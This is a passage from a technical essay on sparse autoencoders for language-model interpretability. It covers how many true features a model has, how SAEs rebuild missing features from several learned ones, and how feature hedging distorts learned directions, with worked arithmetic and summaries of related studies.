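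The overlap makes sharing cheap. If two vectors of length 1 have a cosine similarity of $c$, a single direction halfway between them leaves a squared error of

$$\frac{1-c}{2}$$

for each. At $c = 0.5$ that is 25% of the vector's squared length, at 0.8 it is 10%, and at 0.89 it is 5.5%. An SAE short of space can cover both "cat" and "Cat" with one learned feature and lose only the part that distinguishes them. That remaining part may still be a true feature. The model can hardly ignore it entirely, since capitals affect what comes next, but one feature for "starts with a capital" could supply it for thousands of tokens.

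The number of features can also exceed the number of tokens. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) describes three learned features that respond to apostrophes, each in different contexts. One fires in words such as "I'll" and "they'll", and another in "don't" and "won't". Names that take several tokens, such as "Golden Gate Bridge", may also have features of their own. So the vocabulary size sets neither a lower nor an upper limit on the number of true features.

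### How often the rare tokens occur

Even if premise 3 is true and every token has its own feature, how much a 16,384-wide dictionary would lose depends on how often the missing tokens occur, because an SAE's training loss is averaged over text rather than over the vocabulary.

As an illustration, assume that token frequencies follow Zipf's law with an exponent of 1, so that the token at rank $r$ occurs in proportion to $1/r$. Real token frequencies follow this only roughly. The $n$ commonest tokens then make up a share

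$$\frac{\sum_{r=1}^{n} 1/r}{\sum_{r=1}^{50{,}257} 1/r}$$

of all occurrences. For $n = 16{,}384$, this is $10.28/11.40$, or about 90%. The other 33,873 tokens, two-thirds of the vocabulary, make up about 10%.

| Commonest tokens with their own learned feature | Share of the vocabulary | Share of occurrences |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 2% | 66% |
| 4,096 | 8% | 78% |
| 16,384 | 33% | 90% |

The result is sensitive to the exponent. At 0.8, the 16,384 commonest tokens cover 78% of occurrences, and at 1.2 they cover 97%.

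An SAE that used its whole dictionary this way would have no entries left for context, grammar or subject matter. The last few thousand entries would also add very little, because under the same assumption the token at rank 16,384 occurs about once in 187,000 tokens. A feature for French text or legal language would be useful far more often, so training is unlikely to give each rare token its own entry.

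The illustration also shows why Nanda's SAE is a poor test of the argument. During training, Nanda repeatedly reset any learned feature that fired on fewer than one input in 100,000. Under Zipf's law, only the 8,800 or so most common tokens occur more often than that, so even a perfect detector for any of the other 41,000 could have been reset. Nanda acknowledges that the procedure prevented the SAE from learning truly rare features.

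Almost all the rare features that survived had nearly the same encoder direction, and on one input 95% of them fired together, so they don't look like detectors for rare tokens. Nanda couldn't interpret that direction. A commenter suggested that these features were slowly dying because training pushes useless features to fire as seldom as possible, and that they may all end up doing so in the same way.

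### A table of tokens beside the dictionary

Dooms and Wilhelm tried handling the tokens separately. Their tokenized SAE adds a lookup table with one vector for each vocabulary entry, so the reconstruction becomes

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,a + b_{\text{dec}} + W_{\text{lookup}}(t),$$

where $t$ is the current token. The encoder stays the same. It doesn't need to detect the token, because the table gets the token's identity directly from the text. Each vector in the table starts as the activation that the token produces on its own, and training then adjusts it.

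Dooms and Wilhelm found that adding the table to an SAE with 12,288 learned features in layer 8 of GPT-2 small gave the same reconstruction quality with about 25% fewer active features. The *Tokenized SAEs* post also reports that an SAE with 6,144 learned features and a table beat an ordinary one with 49,152. The runs were short, and the wide SAE was still improving slightly faster at the end. But a bug had frozen the tables at their starting values in most of those runs, which probably held the tokenized SAEs back.

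This is weaker support for one feature per token than it looks, because the table contains 50,257 vectors. With the small dictionary, the total is 56,401, more than the ordinary SAE had. A commenter proposed comparing a tokenized SAE with an ordinary one of about the same total size. The authors agreed that this would be fair but reported no result in that discussion. The experiment does show that token identity accounts for a large part of each activation and that an ordinary SAE uses much of its capacity to represent it.

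The ordinary SAEs in the same experiments are more informative about premise 3. About 25% of the learned features in the 49,152-wide SAE resembled a vector in the table, with cosine similarities between 0.4 and 0.9. That is about 12,000 features for 50,257 tokens, although the dictionary was wide enough to give nearly every token its own feature. The share was as high as 66% in narrower SAEs, but they also had fewer dead features, which may explain part of the difference.

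Dooms and Wilhelm also ran every token through GPT-2 small and checked which learned features responded strongly. Each feature responded to many tokens in narrow SAEs, a few in wider ones, and often just one in the widest. Common tokens tended to have a learned feature to themselves, while rarer tokens shared one with tokens of similar meaning. Among the first 21 features of a public SAE for layer 8, they found nine that responded to a single token, such as "told", or to its close variants, such as "recipe" and "recipes". Four more responded to a group of tokens, such as "solved", "addressed" and "resolved".

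### Counting single-token features

*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) searched 3.9 million learned features from six models for ones that respond to a single word and its variants. An earlier study, *Single-Token Features as Extreme Monosemanticity*, covered 3.5 million features in five models. Both found these features concentrated in layer 0 of some models.

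For GPT-2 small, they used public SAEs that read the residual stream before each layer. At layer 0, the activation is therefore just the token's embedding plus a vector for its position in the text. It contains no context at all, so this is where the vocabulary argument should work best. Yet only 331 of the 24,576 learned features at layer 0 met the criteria, and the other eleven layers had 33 between them. (The paper's headline figure of 1.48% divides the total for all twelve layers by the width of one.)

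The criteria are strict, however. The token must be a complete word, and it and its variants must account for at least 60% of the feature's 20 strongest responses. Dropping the complete-word condition raises the total from 364 to 4,227. The strongest response must also exceed the next one by a wide margin, even if both come from the same word. An ideal token detector, which responds equally strongly every time its word appears, would fail this test, so the count is probably much too low.

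Many of the features that passed still cover several vocabulary entries. The "sovereign" feature also responds to "sovereignty" and "sovereigns", and the "Egyptian" feature also responds to "Egypt".

About two-thirds of the words these features respond to rank between 1,000 and 10,000 in frequency, and only 5.7% are in the top 1,000. Cho and colleagues suggest that rare tokens have to share features, while the model handles very common words through their context. The apostrophe features fit this explanation, since separate features for a token's different uses help an SAE more when the token is very common.

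Wider dictionaries have more single-token features, both in number and as a share of the total. As the width grew from 3,072 to 24,576, the share rose from 0.8% to 1.48%, so an eightfold increase in width produced about 15 times as many single-token features. Even at the larger width, there were very few compared with the number of tokens in the vocabulary.

Cho and colleagues also deleted these features from the activations to see whether the model uses them, this time selecting features by how closely their decoder directions match token embeddings. In 178 of 208 combinations of layer and SAE, deleting one lowered the model's score for its token significantly more than deleting a comparable feature did. So the directions carry information about individual tokens. But in one family of SAEs, LlamaScope, the token stayed close to its original rank in a readout at the same layer 96 to 98% of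 the time after the deletion, apparently because other learned features carried the same information.

### A dictionary with room for every token

In *VASAE*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) made the dictionary exactly as wide as the vocabulary to remove the shortage of space, with 50,257 learned features for GPT-2 small and 128,256 for Llama 3.1 8B. They compared three versions, each with at most 32 active features per input.

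In the strictest version, the decoder directions were fixed to the token embeddings, and only the encoder was trained. On GPT-2 small, this version did worse on average across the layers than always guessing the mean activation, while an ordinary SAE of the same width explained 96.5% of the variance. The strict version had no bias vector to supply the mean, which may account for some of the gap. But token embeddings alone are not enough to describe what the later layers contain.

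In the ordinary SAE, the learned directions had no obvious relation to the embeddings. The closest embedding typically had a cosine similarity of 0.1 to 0.2, about what a random direction would give. Cho and colleagues found an average of 0.67 for their single-token features. Most of those features describe the embeddings directly, while Zhang and colleagues read the activations after each layer. The lookup tables show that the later activations still encode token identity, but apparently not along the original embedding directions.

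The third version added a mild reward for having each learned direction close to some token's embedding. It reconstructed activations as well as the ordinary SAE, and in all but the last layer of GPT-2 small, 89 to 94% of the learned features had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to an embedding. But they covered only 53 to 56% of the vocabulary, because many features were close to the embeddings of the same tokens. More than 22,000 tokens had no learned feature, although the dictionary had room for all of them.

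The paper interprets the high alignment as a way to name features, not as proof of what they mean. The percentages also include any learned features that never fire, which can move toward an embedding without making the reconstruction worse. Still, the coverage figures show that a dictionary with room for one feature per token doesn't automatically learn a feature for each token.

### Larger vocabularies

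SAE widths haven't kept pace with vocabularies. Google's Gemma models have about 256,000 tokens, and a common width for their SAEs is still 16,384.

| Model | Tokens in the vocabulary | Width of SAEs studied by Cho and colleagues | Tokens per learned feature |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 small | 50,257 | 24,576 | 2.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 128,256 | 32,768 | 3.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B | About 256,000 | 16,384 | 15.6 |

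If token frequencies follow Zipf's law with an exponent of 1, the 16,384 most common tokens in Gemma's 256,000-token vocabulary cover about 79% of occurrences, compared with 90% for GPT-2 small. A dictionary ten times as wide would still be too small to give every Gemma token its own learned feature.

Under the strict criteria, Cho and colleagues put the share of single-token features in the SAEs for Gemma 2 2B at 0.47%, or 77 in a dictionary of 16,384. Their embedding-based method gives higher figures, up to just under 1% at this width. But it is limited to the 1% of features in each layer that favour one embedding most sharply, so it can never find more than that.

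### Estimating the number of true features directly

Sharkey, Braun and Millidge used a method that doesn't rely on the vocabulary. They used data whose true features they knew to look for signs that a dictionary is wide enough, then looked for the same signs in a language model.

Their synthetic data had 512 true features with random directions in 256 dimensions. On average, five were active at a time, with strengths between 0 and 1. Some features were commoner than others, and some tended to occur together. The SAEs were of the simplest kind, with a ReLU and an L1 penalty. To measure success, the researchers used the mean maximum cosine similarity (MMCS), here between the true features and the learned ones:

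$$\text{MMCS} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G} \max_j \cos(d_j, w_g).$$

Here $G$ is the number of true features, $w_g$ is a true direction, and $d_j$ is a learned direction. A score of 1 means the dictionary contains every true feature.

The SAEs recovered almost all the true features when the dictionary was between one and eight times as wide as the number of true features. Beyond that, recovery fell slowly. Wider dictionaries also needed a stronger L1 penalty. These results suggested that one could choose a generous width, but doing so requires a rough estimate of the number of true features.

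The researchers proposed three signs:

- Some learned features die. In the synthetic data, this almost never happened until the dictionary was wider than the number of true features, unless the penalty was too strong.
- The reconstruction error stays nearly constant over a range of penalties before it jumps. In a dictionary that is too narrow, any increase in sparsity makes the reconstruction worse.
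- Dictionaries of different widths agree. If two dictionaries have both found the true features, the features in the smaller one should all have close matches in the larger one.

They then trained SAEs on a six-layer language model with 31 million parameters. In its second layer, the three signs gave no consistent answer.

| Sign | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Dead features | None, even with 102,400 learned features |
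| Flat reconstruction error | Sharp improvement in the combined loss at about 1,000 learned features, a flat region at about 32,000, no clear peak |
| Agreement between widths | Average similarity never above about 0.4 |

The researchers called the absence of dead features very weak evidence that this small model has more than 100,000 true features, twice the size of its vocabulary, and there are good reasons to agree. They counted a learned feature as dead only if it hadn't fired in 3,000 batches of 256 activations, or 768,000 inputs. A feature could fire once in half a million inputs, contribute almost nothing and still count as alive. Nanda's SAE had no dead features either, so by this test its 16,384 entries were too few, but 60% of them were nearly useless.

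Their report is also inconsistent about which activations the SAEs take as input. The methods section describes the 1,024 neurons of an MLP, while the conclusion refers to a 256-dimensional residual stream. The estimate is therefore either 100 or 400 features per dimension.

The agreement test has a problem even in the synthetic data, where the chart appears to show the highest agreement for a dictionary half as wide as the number of true features. A dictionary that narrow could agree well with wider ones if it learned the most common true features correctly and left out the rest. In the language model, agreement could also be low because of the undertraining the researchers suspected.

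The test also assumes that there is one correct dictionary for SAEs to converge on. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) gives reason to doubt this, based on swapping groups of similar learned features between SAEs of different widths. Some features in the wider SAEs were finer versions of features in the narrower ones, so two dictionaries can disagree because they divide the same information differently. But the wider SAEs also had new features, which carried information the narrower ones had left out. These are more direct evidence of missing features than vocabulary size is, and finding them doesn't require knowing how many features there are in total.

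## How a missing feature is rebuilt from several learned ones

A missing feature has no entry in the SAE's dictionary, but it is still part of the activation the SAE has to reproduce. The SAE may approximate the feature by activating several learned features whose directions add up to something close to it. Training may also have mixed the missing feature into the directions of some learned features. Whatever the SAE doesn't reproduce in either way stays in the reconstruction error. All three can happen to the same missing feature, in varying proportions.

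The SAE rebuilds the missing feature separately for each input, using the same fixed dictionary. Its output appears to show several features, none of whose labels describes the feature that was actually present.

### Exact combinations and short ones

Suppose a missing feature has direction $w$, of length 1, and is active with strength $s$. It adds the vector $sw$ to the activation. To rebuild it exactly, the SAE needs amounts $a_j$ such that

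$$s w = \sum_j a_j d_j,$$

where the $d_j$ are the decoder's directions. A dictionary of 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions normally spans the whole space, so such amounts exist. In fact there are infinitely many solutions, because 768 equations leave 15,616 of the 16,384 unknowns free.

An SAE can't use negative amounts, which rules out many of these solutions. But with 16,384 random directions, some solutions almost certainly remain, and Carathéodory's theorem guarantees that one of them uses at most 768 directions.

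An SAE with an L0 of 40 uses about 40 directions to represent the entire activation. Those directions span only a 40-dimensional slice of the space, so the SAE can only approximate a missing feature with a combination of learned ones. According to *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026), an SAE's output is meaningful only if the encoder selects consistently among the many combinations that reproduce the same activation. When the true feature is missing from the dictionary, even a perfectly consistent encoder can only select a substitute.

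### A worked example

Take a missing feature of strength 10 that has a cosine similarity of 0.7 with one learned feature and 0.5 with another. The two learned directions are perpendicular to each other. If they are the first two axes, the missing feature contributes

$$10\,w = (7,\; 5,\; 5.1).$$

The third number is the part of $w$ that lies outside the plane of the two learned directions. The best amounts $a_1$ and $a_2$ minimise $\|10w - a_1 d_1 - a_2 d_2\|^2$. When the learned directions are perpendicular, each best amount is the missing feature's strength times its cosine similarity to that direction, which gives $10 \times 0.7 = 7$ and $10 \times 0.5 = 5$. Together they capture $0.7^2 + 0.5^2 = 74\%$ of the squared length. The other 26% is the squared error, so the error has length $10\sqrt{0.26} \approx 5.1$.

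An encoder that uses the same directions as the decoder arrives at these amounts in one pass, since its scores are the dot products 7 and 5. Whether the learned features fire depends on their thresholds. With a threshold of 4 for both, the result changes with the strength of the missing feature:

| Strength of the missing feature | Encoder scores | Learned features that fire | Squared length captured |
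| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 7 and 5 | Both | 74% |
| 7 | 4.9 and 3.5 | One | 49% |
| 5 | 3.5 and 2.5 | None | 0% |

The same missing feature can show up as two learned features in one sentence, as one in another, and only as reconstruction error in a third.

The missing feature's contribution adds to those of the other features in the activation. If the true feature behind the first learned direction is present with strength 4, the score becomes 11, and the output doesn't show that 7 of it came from the missing feature. If a learned direction has a negative similarity with the missing feature, its score falls, and its own feature may fail to fire even when present. In a TopK SAE, the two substitutes take up two of the $k$ places, which may push out weaker features that are present.

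If the two learned directions overlap, a single pass of scoring no longer finds the best amounts. With a cosine similarity of 0.4 between them, the scores are still 7 and 5, but the best amounts drop to about 6.0 and 2.6, because each direction already supplies part of the other. Using the raw scores overshoots and leaves 54% of the squared length as error, instead of 45%. A trained encoder can correct for this, since its directions don't have to equal the decoder's, but the same weights have to work for every input. A reader commenting on *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, a 2024 post by Bussmann and Leask, suspected that this limit of single-layer encoders causes a large part of SAEs' error, but had not measured it.

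### Why a short combination suggests shared meaning

The example works with two learned features because both are close to the missing one. Among 16,384 random directions in 768 dimensions, the closest has a cosine similarity of only about 0.14 to the missing feature, so it captures 2% of the squared length. Capturing 74% would take 38 perpendicular directions at that similarity. But the similarity falls to about 0.10 by the 38th closest direction, so I estimate that the closest 38 together would capture about a third. They would also use up nearly all the active features of a typical SAE.

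If two or three learned features capture most of a missing one, their directions overlap with it far more than chance would produce, most likely because they share some of its meaning. This inference weakens as the combination includes more features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B whose decoder directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting directions. These SAEs explained about 79% of the variance, against 85% for fully trained ones. Their directions weren't fully random, since the constraint left 36% of each direction's squared length free to adapt. But the comparison allowed about 160 active features per input, and that many can together reconstruct much of an activation even if none is individually close to anything in it.

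Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, describe a case where rebuilding one direction took many learned features. They computed the "refusal direction" of a small chat model, Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, as the difference between its average activations on harmful and harmless instructions. They trained two SAEs with 32,768 learned features each, one on chat conversations and the other on general web text, and fitted the refusal direction with the most relevant features of each. It took more than 32 features from the web-text SAE to fit the direction better than a single feature from the chat SAE did.

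The chat SAE's top feature fired at the end of harmful requests, just before a refusal. Of the web-text SAE's top two features, one fired on markers that often ended an assistant's reply, and the other on line breaks, often in text about chemistry. Neither description suggests refusal. The fit also allowed negative amounts of a feature, so the web-text SAE's own encoder would probably need even more features. But the refusal direction may not be a single true feature, because a difference between averages can combine several.

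### Adding features from a wider dictionary

Bussmann and Leask tested what a narrow SAE does without the features that only a wider one had learned. Their method, SAE stitching, copies features from the wide SAE into the narrow one and measures the change in error. They and other researchers extended the work in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*.

They trained eight SAEs on the same activations, from the residual stream before layer 8 of GPT-2 small, and doubled the width each time. Five of them show the trend:

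| Width | L0 | Mean squared error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 |
| 1,536 | 39.5 | 2.22 |
| 6,144 | 43.8 | 1.63 |
| 24,576 | 42.9 | 1.33 |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 |

The error fell by 58% from the narrowest autoencoder to the widest, while the number of active features rose only from 35 to 44. The extra width could have gone to new features or to finer versions of old ones.

Bussmann and Leask took a 768-wide SAE and added the features of a 1,536-wide SAE to it one at a time. They called an added feature similar if its cosine similarity with at least one feature in the 768-wide SAE was above 0.7, and new otherwise.

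| Feature from the 1,536-wide SAE | Adding it lowered the error | Adding it raised the error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New | 628 | 29 |
| Similar | 281 | 598 |

Adding all 657 new features at once cut the error by almost 10%, about half of the difference in error between the two SAEs. Adding similar features mostly increased the error because the narrow SAE was already reproducing what they represent, so they duplicated that information.

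Bussmann and Leask call the 0.7 threshold somewhat arbitrary, but there is an arithmetic reason why the effect of adding a feature changes sign near it. Suppose the narrow SAE's best reconstruction of a missing feature captures a share $c$ of its squared length, leaving an error of $1-c$. Adding the feature at full strength supplies the missing part but doubles the part already rebuilt, so the error becomes $c$, which is lower only if $c$ is below one half. A single learned feature with a cosine similarity of 0.7 to the missing one captures $0.7^2$, or 49%, of its squared length.

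The same arithmetic gives some idea of how much is rebuilt. The missing feature in the worked example counts as new because its closest neighbour is at 0.7. But the narrow SAE already rebuilds 74% of it, so adding it would raise the error from 26% to 74%. Only 29 of the 657 new features raised the error when added. If the wider SAE's features are close to true ones and fire at about the right strength, the 768-wide SAE was rebuilding less than half of nearly every feature it lacked.

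A wider dictionary may rebuild missing features better. When the researchers repeated the test on Gemma 2 2B, adding features from a 32,768-wide SAE to a 16,384-wide one, the effect changed sign at a cosine similarity of about 0.4. A neighbour at that similarity captures only 16% of the missing feature's squared length. If the same arithmetic applies here, other learned features supplied roughly another third, which would fit an SAE that rebuilds features from several parts. The paper doesn't test this explanation, and differences between the models or the types of SAE could also have moved the threshold.

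Features in the larger SAE that resemble features in the smaller one can replace them instead of being added alongside them. The researchers grouped features from both SAEs by cosine similarity and exchanged whole groups. This nearly always reduced the number of active features. Most individual exchanges raised the error slightly, although the paper reports an improvement on average. The researchers could move gradually from a width of 768 to 12,288 by adding new features and then exchanging similar ones.

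Bussmann and Leask also collected only the new features from SAEs of increasing width and retrained the decoder. The combined SAE, with about 40,000 features, had a lower error than the ordinary SAE with 98,304. But these combined SAEs use many more features at once, so the lower error is weak evidence about which dictionary is better. One with 10,485 learned features had an L0 of 110, compared with 44 for an ordinary SAE of width 12,288.

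### Breaking learned features into parts

Some features in the wider SAEs were close to several features in the narrower ones, which suggests that each is a combination of those narrower-SAE features. The paper illustrates this with three colours and three shapes. A narrow SAE might learn six features, one for each colour and each shape, and use two of them to represent a blue square. A wider SAE could learn all nine combinations and use only one at a time, which the sparsity penalty favours.

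In that example, the narrow SAE's description is the correct one. If the model represents "blue" and "square" along perpendicular directions and has no separate direction for "blue square", the combination is their sum, and the two learned features rebuild it without error. So a feature that appears only in a wider SAE may not be a true feature that the narrower one missed.

The researchers looked for such combinations by training a meta-SAE, an SAE whose inputs are the decoder directions of another SAE. Theirs had 2,304 entries and used about four to describe each of the 49,152 directions in a GPT-2 SAE. It broke a feature for Albert Einstein into parts for science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. It broke a feature for the Android operating system into parts for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

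The parts explained 55% of the variance in the directions. In Einstein's case, the unexplained variance may include whatever distinguishes him from other famous scientists. The researchers also gave GPT-4o-mini descriptions of a feature's parts and asked it to pick the feature out of five. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. But the four wrong answers were random features, so the test doesn't show whether the parts are enough to tell Einstein from Edison.

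The entries in the meta-SAE resembled the features of ordinary SAEs of a similar width. When the researchers replaced each entry with the closest feature from such an SAE and retrained the encoder, the reconstruction got only slightly worse. A narrow dictionary that lacks a feature, such as one for Einstein, therefore often contains the directions needed to roughly reconstruct it. The experiment doesn't show whether the dictionary's own encoder combines those directions on real text, because it used a retrained encoder and presented each feature's direction alone, without the dozens of other features in a real activation.

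### The case against canonical units

From these results, the paper argues against the idea that a large enough SAE will find a model's canonical units, a set of features that is unique, complete and impossible to break down further. Stitching shows that narrow SAEs are incomplete, and meta-SAEs suggest that the features of wide SAEs can be broken down. The paper concludes that no single width is likely to give the right set of features, and recommends trying several widths and choosing the one that suits the task.

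Adding hundreds of features lowered the error almost every time, which is strong evidence that narrow SAEs are incomplete. A much wider SAE might still be complete, and the paper tested only two language models and no very wide SAEs.

The evidence that features can be broken down is weaker. If the model has a separate direction for Einstein that overlaps with its directions for scientists and famous people, a meta-SAE would give much the same list of parts as it would if the Einstein feature were only their sum. The 45% left over could be that separate direction, or it could mean that four parts are too few.

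How consistently SAEs learn the same features depends on the SAE. When the researchers compared GPT-2 SAEs of the same width, 94% of the features had a counterpart with a cosine similarity above 0.7. But in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that only 30% of the features in a 131,000-entry SAE for Llama 3 8B reappeared when they changed the random starting weights. They also found that SAEs with an L1 penalty, the kind used for GPT-2 in the stitching experiments, were more stable than TopK SAEs. The same missing feature could therefore appear under different sets of labels in two SAEs that differ only in their starting weights.

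### The labels that a reader sees

Researchers usually label a learned feature based on the texts that activate it most strongly. When an SAE rebuilds a missing feature from several learned ones, each learned feature's label may be accurate for most of its uses, but none of the labels describes the missing feature.

Bussmann and Leask found a feature for the phrase "make sure" in their 1,536-wide SAE that had no counterpart in the 768-wide one. The closest features in the narrow dictionary were:

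- "suggest", "note" and "report", with a cosine similarity of 0.35
- "surely", "no doubt" and "probably", with 0.30
- "protect", "security" and "privacy", also with 0.30

All three features are related to making sure of something, but someone who saw their labels together would have trouble guessing the phrase "make sure". Even if all three fired and were perpendicular, they would capture only about 30% of the missing feature. The narrow SAE's error also suggests that much of the feature was lost. It was 0.77 higher than the wider SAE's on inputs with the "make sure" feature, compared with 0.48 higher on inputs without it.

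A further problem, according to *PolySAE* (2026), is that different meanings can be rebuilt from the same features. An SAE without a feature for "Starbucks" might use one for "star" and one for "coffee". Both would also fire in a passage that happened to mention a star and some coffee, so the output wouldn't distinguish that passage from one about the company. The paper proposes a decoder with extra terms for interactions between features, so that a combination can contribute something that its parts don't.

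A concept doesn't have to be rare or obscure to be spread over several learned features. In controlled experiments, *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) found that each learned feature corresponded to at most one concept, but each concept was spread across many features. A text can therefore have more feature labels than concepts, even when every label is correct.

### Learned features that fire together

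If an SAE regularly rebuilds a missing feature from the same learned features, those features should fire together more often than they would by chance. Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom, in *Compositionality and Ambiguity* (2024), searched for such groups in SAEs for GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B. They measured the link between each pair of learned features by dividing the number of tokens on which both fired by the number on which at least one did. They then dropped the weaker links until the largest remaining group had at most 200 features.

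Most features did not end up in any group. In GPT-2 small, the groups became smaller and the features more independent as the dictionary width increased from 768 to 49,152. One would expect this if wider dictionaries have separate entries for things that narrower ones have to rebuild, but it would also happen if broad features split into narrow ones that rarely overlap.

One group of features in a 16,384-wide SAE for Gemma 2 2B fired on the word "of" in phrases about quantity. It included features for "one of", "some of" and "all of". On "most of", the "some of" and "all of" features fired together, along with the "one of" feature, which was active throughout the group. When the "some of" feature was the stronger of the first two, the phrase tended to be "many of", and when the "all of" feature was stronger, it tended to be "almost all of".

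Another group of features, in layer 0 of GPT-2 small, shows how misleading a single label can be. The group had one feature for each day of the week and an eighth that looked like a second Tuesday feature, judging by its strongest examples. Within the group, this eighth feature marked day names with no space in front of them. For "Friday" without a space, a reader would therefore see one label for Friday and another for Tuesday.

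In other groups, the combinations seemed to reflect ambiguity. GPT-2 small has separate learned features for "how" in questions such as "How did you guys meet?" and in statements such as "how difficult this issue is". Both fired on phrases such as "how I train you", which could be either. Clarke and colleagues suggest that the model may be representing both readings at once. If so, the dictionary isn't missing a feature here, and both labels are correct.

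### A rebuilt feature or several real ones

Co-occurrence alone doesn't show whether the SAE is rebuilding a missing feature or detecting two features it has learned. In the worked example, the SAE outputs 7 and 5, and it would output the same if the two learned features were truly present with those strengths. Only the error differs, with an extra component of length 5.1 when a missing feature is the cause. In a real SAE, that component is mixed with everything else the SAE fails to reproduce, so a researcher would have to compare the average error over many inputs. Bussmann and Leask could do this for "make sure" because they used a wider SAE to find the relevant inputs.

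The relative strengths of the learned features also help distinguish one missing feature from two independent ones. A single missing feature always produces both learned features in the same proportion, here 7 to 5, as long as both fire and little else affects their scores, while two independent features vary separately. In the quantity group, the proportion changed smoothly with the meaning, so one missing "most of" feature can't explain it. The model may represent quantity as a mixture of two directions, or the dictionary may be missing several features for different quantities. Even a constant proportion wouldn't prove that a feature is missing, since two true features might always occur together in the same proportion.

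How the SAE was trained also affects how much the categories mix. Clarke and colleagues found a similar quantity group in an SAE of the same width for the same layer, but with an L0 of 22 instead of about 80. The categories in that group were much more distinct. The language model was the same, so some of the mixing in the denser SAE came from the SAE itself.

More generally, a set of active features can't always be read as a list of ingredients. *Beyond a Bag of Features* reports that this reading worked for a toy model on synthetic inputs, but that controlled changes to the meaning of natural text didn't change the set of active features to a matching degree.

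Researchers can tell the cases apart with certainty only on synthetic data. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) used activations with 16,384 known features and SAEs with 4,096 entries, and treated the 4,096 most frequent features as learned and the other 12,288 as missing. Chanin also built an ideal SAE in which each entry has the direction of one frequent feature and fires exactly when that feature is present. This SAE never rebuilds a missing feature, because that would require an entry to fire when its own feature is absent. A trained SAE can lower its error by firing entries when their features are absent, but this makes its labels less accurate.

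Chanin then checked whether common SAE benchmarks track the match between learned and true directions. One benchmark, Targeted Probe Perturbation, removes the learned features that matter most for detecting one property and tests whether related properties are still detectable. Its scores tracked SAE quality better for groups of missing features than for groups of learned ones, with correlations of 0.42 to 0.75 compared with −0.03 to 0.60. Chanin suspects that the benchmark partly measures how learned and missing features mix. The pattern varied a lot in other synthetic models, so the score does not reliably detect rebuilt features in a real model.

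## How missing features distort the learned directions

An SAE rebuilds a missing feature by adding up several learned features, each of which may still point along a true feature. Training can also change the learned directions themselves, so that a learned feature mostly follows one true feature but contains smaller parts of others that have no dictionary entry of their own.

Because a distorted direction is part of the dictionary, it changes the output every time its learned feature fires, even if the missing feature is absent, whereas rebuilding the missing feature changes the output only on inputs where that feature is present. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) named this distortion feature hedging and traced it to the squared reconstruction error.

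### Two true features and one learned feature

Suppose a model has a feature for dogs and a feature for poodles, with perpendicular directions of length 1. Each has strength 1 when active. Only the dog feature is active on 30% of inputs, both are active on 10%, and neither is active on the other 60%.

The SAE has room for one learned feature. For simplicity, it has no biases and uses the same direction $d$, of length 1, in the encoder and the decoder. Its output is $(d \cdot x)\,d$, which leaves a squared error of $\|x\|^2 - (d \cdot x)^2$. The average over all inputs is

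$$\mathbb{E}\|x\|^2 - d^\top M d, \qquad M = \mathbb{E}[x x^\top] = \begin{pmatrix} 0.4 & 0.1 \\ 0.1 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Each diagonal entry of $M$ is the share of inputs on which one feature is active, and each off-diagonal entry is the share on which both are. The first term of the error is $0.3 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 2 = 0.5$ for every $d$. The best direction therefore maximises $d^\top M d$, so it is the eigenvector of $M$ with the largest eigenvalue.

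The eigenvalues solve $\mu^2 - 0.5\mu + 0.03 = 0$, and the larger one is 0.430. The first row of $M d = \mu d$ then gives

$$\frac{d_2}{d_1} = \frac{0.430 - 0.4}{0.1} \approx 0.30.$$

Scaled to length 1, the direction is about $(0.96, 0.29)$. These two numbers are its cosine similarities with the dog and poodle features. The average squared error is $0.5 - 0.43 = 0.07$, compared with 0.10 for a learned feature that points exactly along the dog feature.

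| Active features | Output of the exact dog direction | Squared error | Output of the best direction | Squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dog | (1, 0) | 0 | (0.92, 0.28) | 0.08 |
| Dog and poodle | (1, 0) | 1 | (1.19, 0.36) | 0.45 |

With the best direction, the SAE reconstructs every dog as slightly poodle. This adds a small error on the 30% of inputs with non-poodle dogs, but it lowers the average error because it more than halves a large error on the 10% with poodles.

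Some mixing always pays in this setup. If $d$ points along the dog direction plus $t$ times the poodle direction, the average error is

$$\frac{0.3\,t^2 + 0.1\,(1-t)^2}{1+t^2}.$$

For small $t$, the error that mixing adds grows with $t^2$, while the error it removes grows with $t$. An earlier post by the same researchers, also called *Feature Hedging*, solves this case with a quadratic equation and gets the same direction. The exact dog direction is a solution only if poodles never occur.

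The mixture becomes more even as the second feature becomes more common. If the dog feature is active alone on 10% of inputs and together with the poodle feature on 30%, the best direction has a similarity of 0.76 to the dog feature and 0.65 to the poodle feature. Chanin and colleagues plotted the loss for both sets of probabilities and found that an L1 penalty of 0.1 didn't move the minimum.

### How correlation sets the direction of mixing

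Chanin and colleagues also trained SAEs with one learned feature, this time with biases, on two perpendicular true features in 50 dimensions. The first true feature was active on 25% of inputs. They varied how often the second was active, both when the first was active and when it wasn't.

A simple calculation predicts the results. Suppose the learned feature fires exactly when the first true feature is active, always at the same strength. The SAE then minimizes squared error by outputting the average activation when the first feature is active and the average activation when it is inactive. Only the bias contributes in the inactive case, so the bias has to contain the average amount of the second feature in that case. The learned feature has to supply the difference between the two averages.

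| Relation between the features | Second feature's frequency when the first is active | When the first is inactive | Difference | What the trained SAE's learned feature contained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
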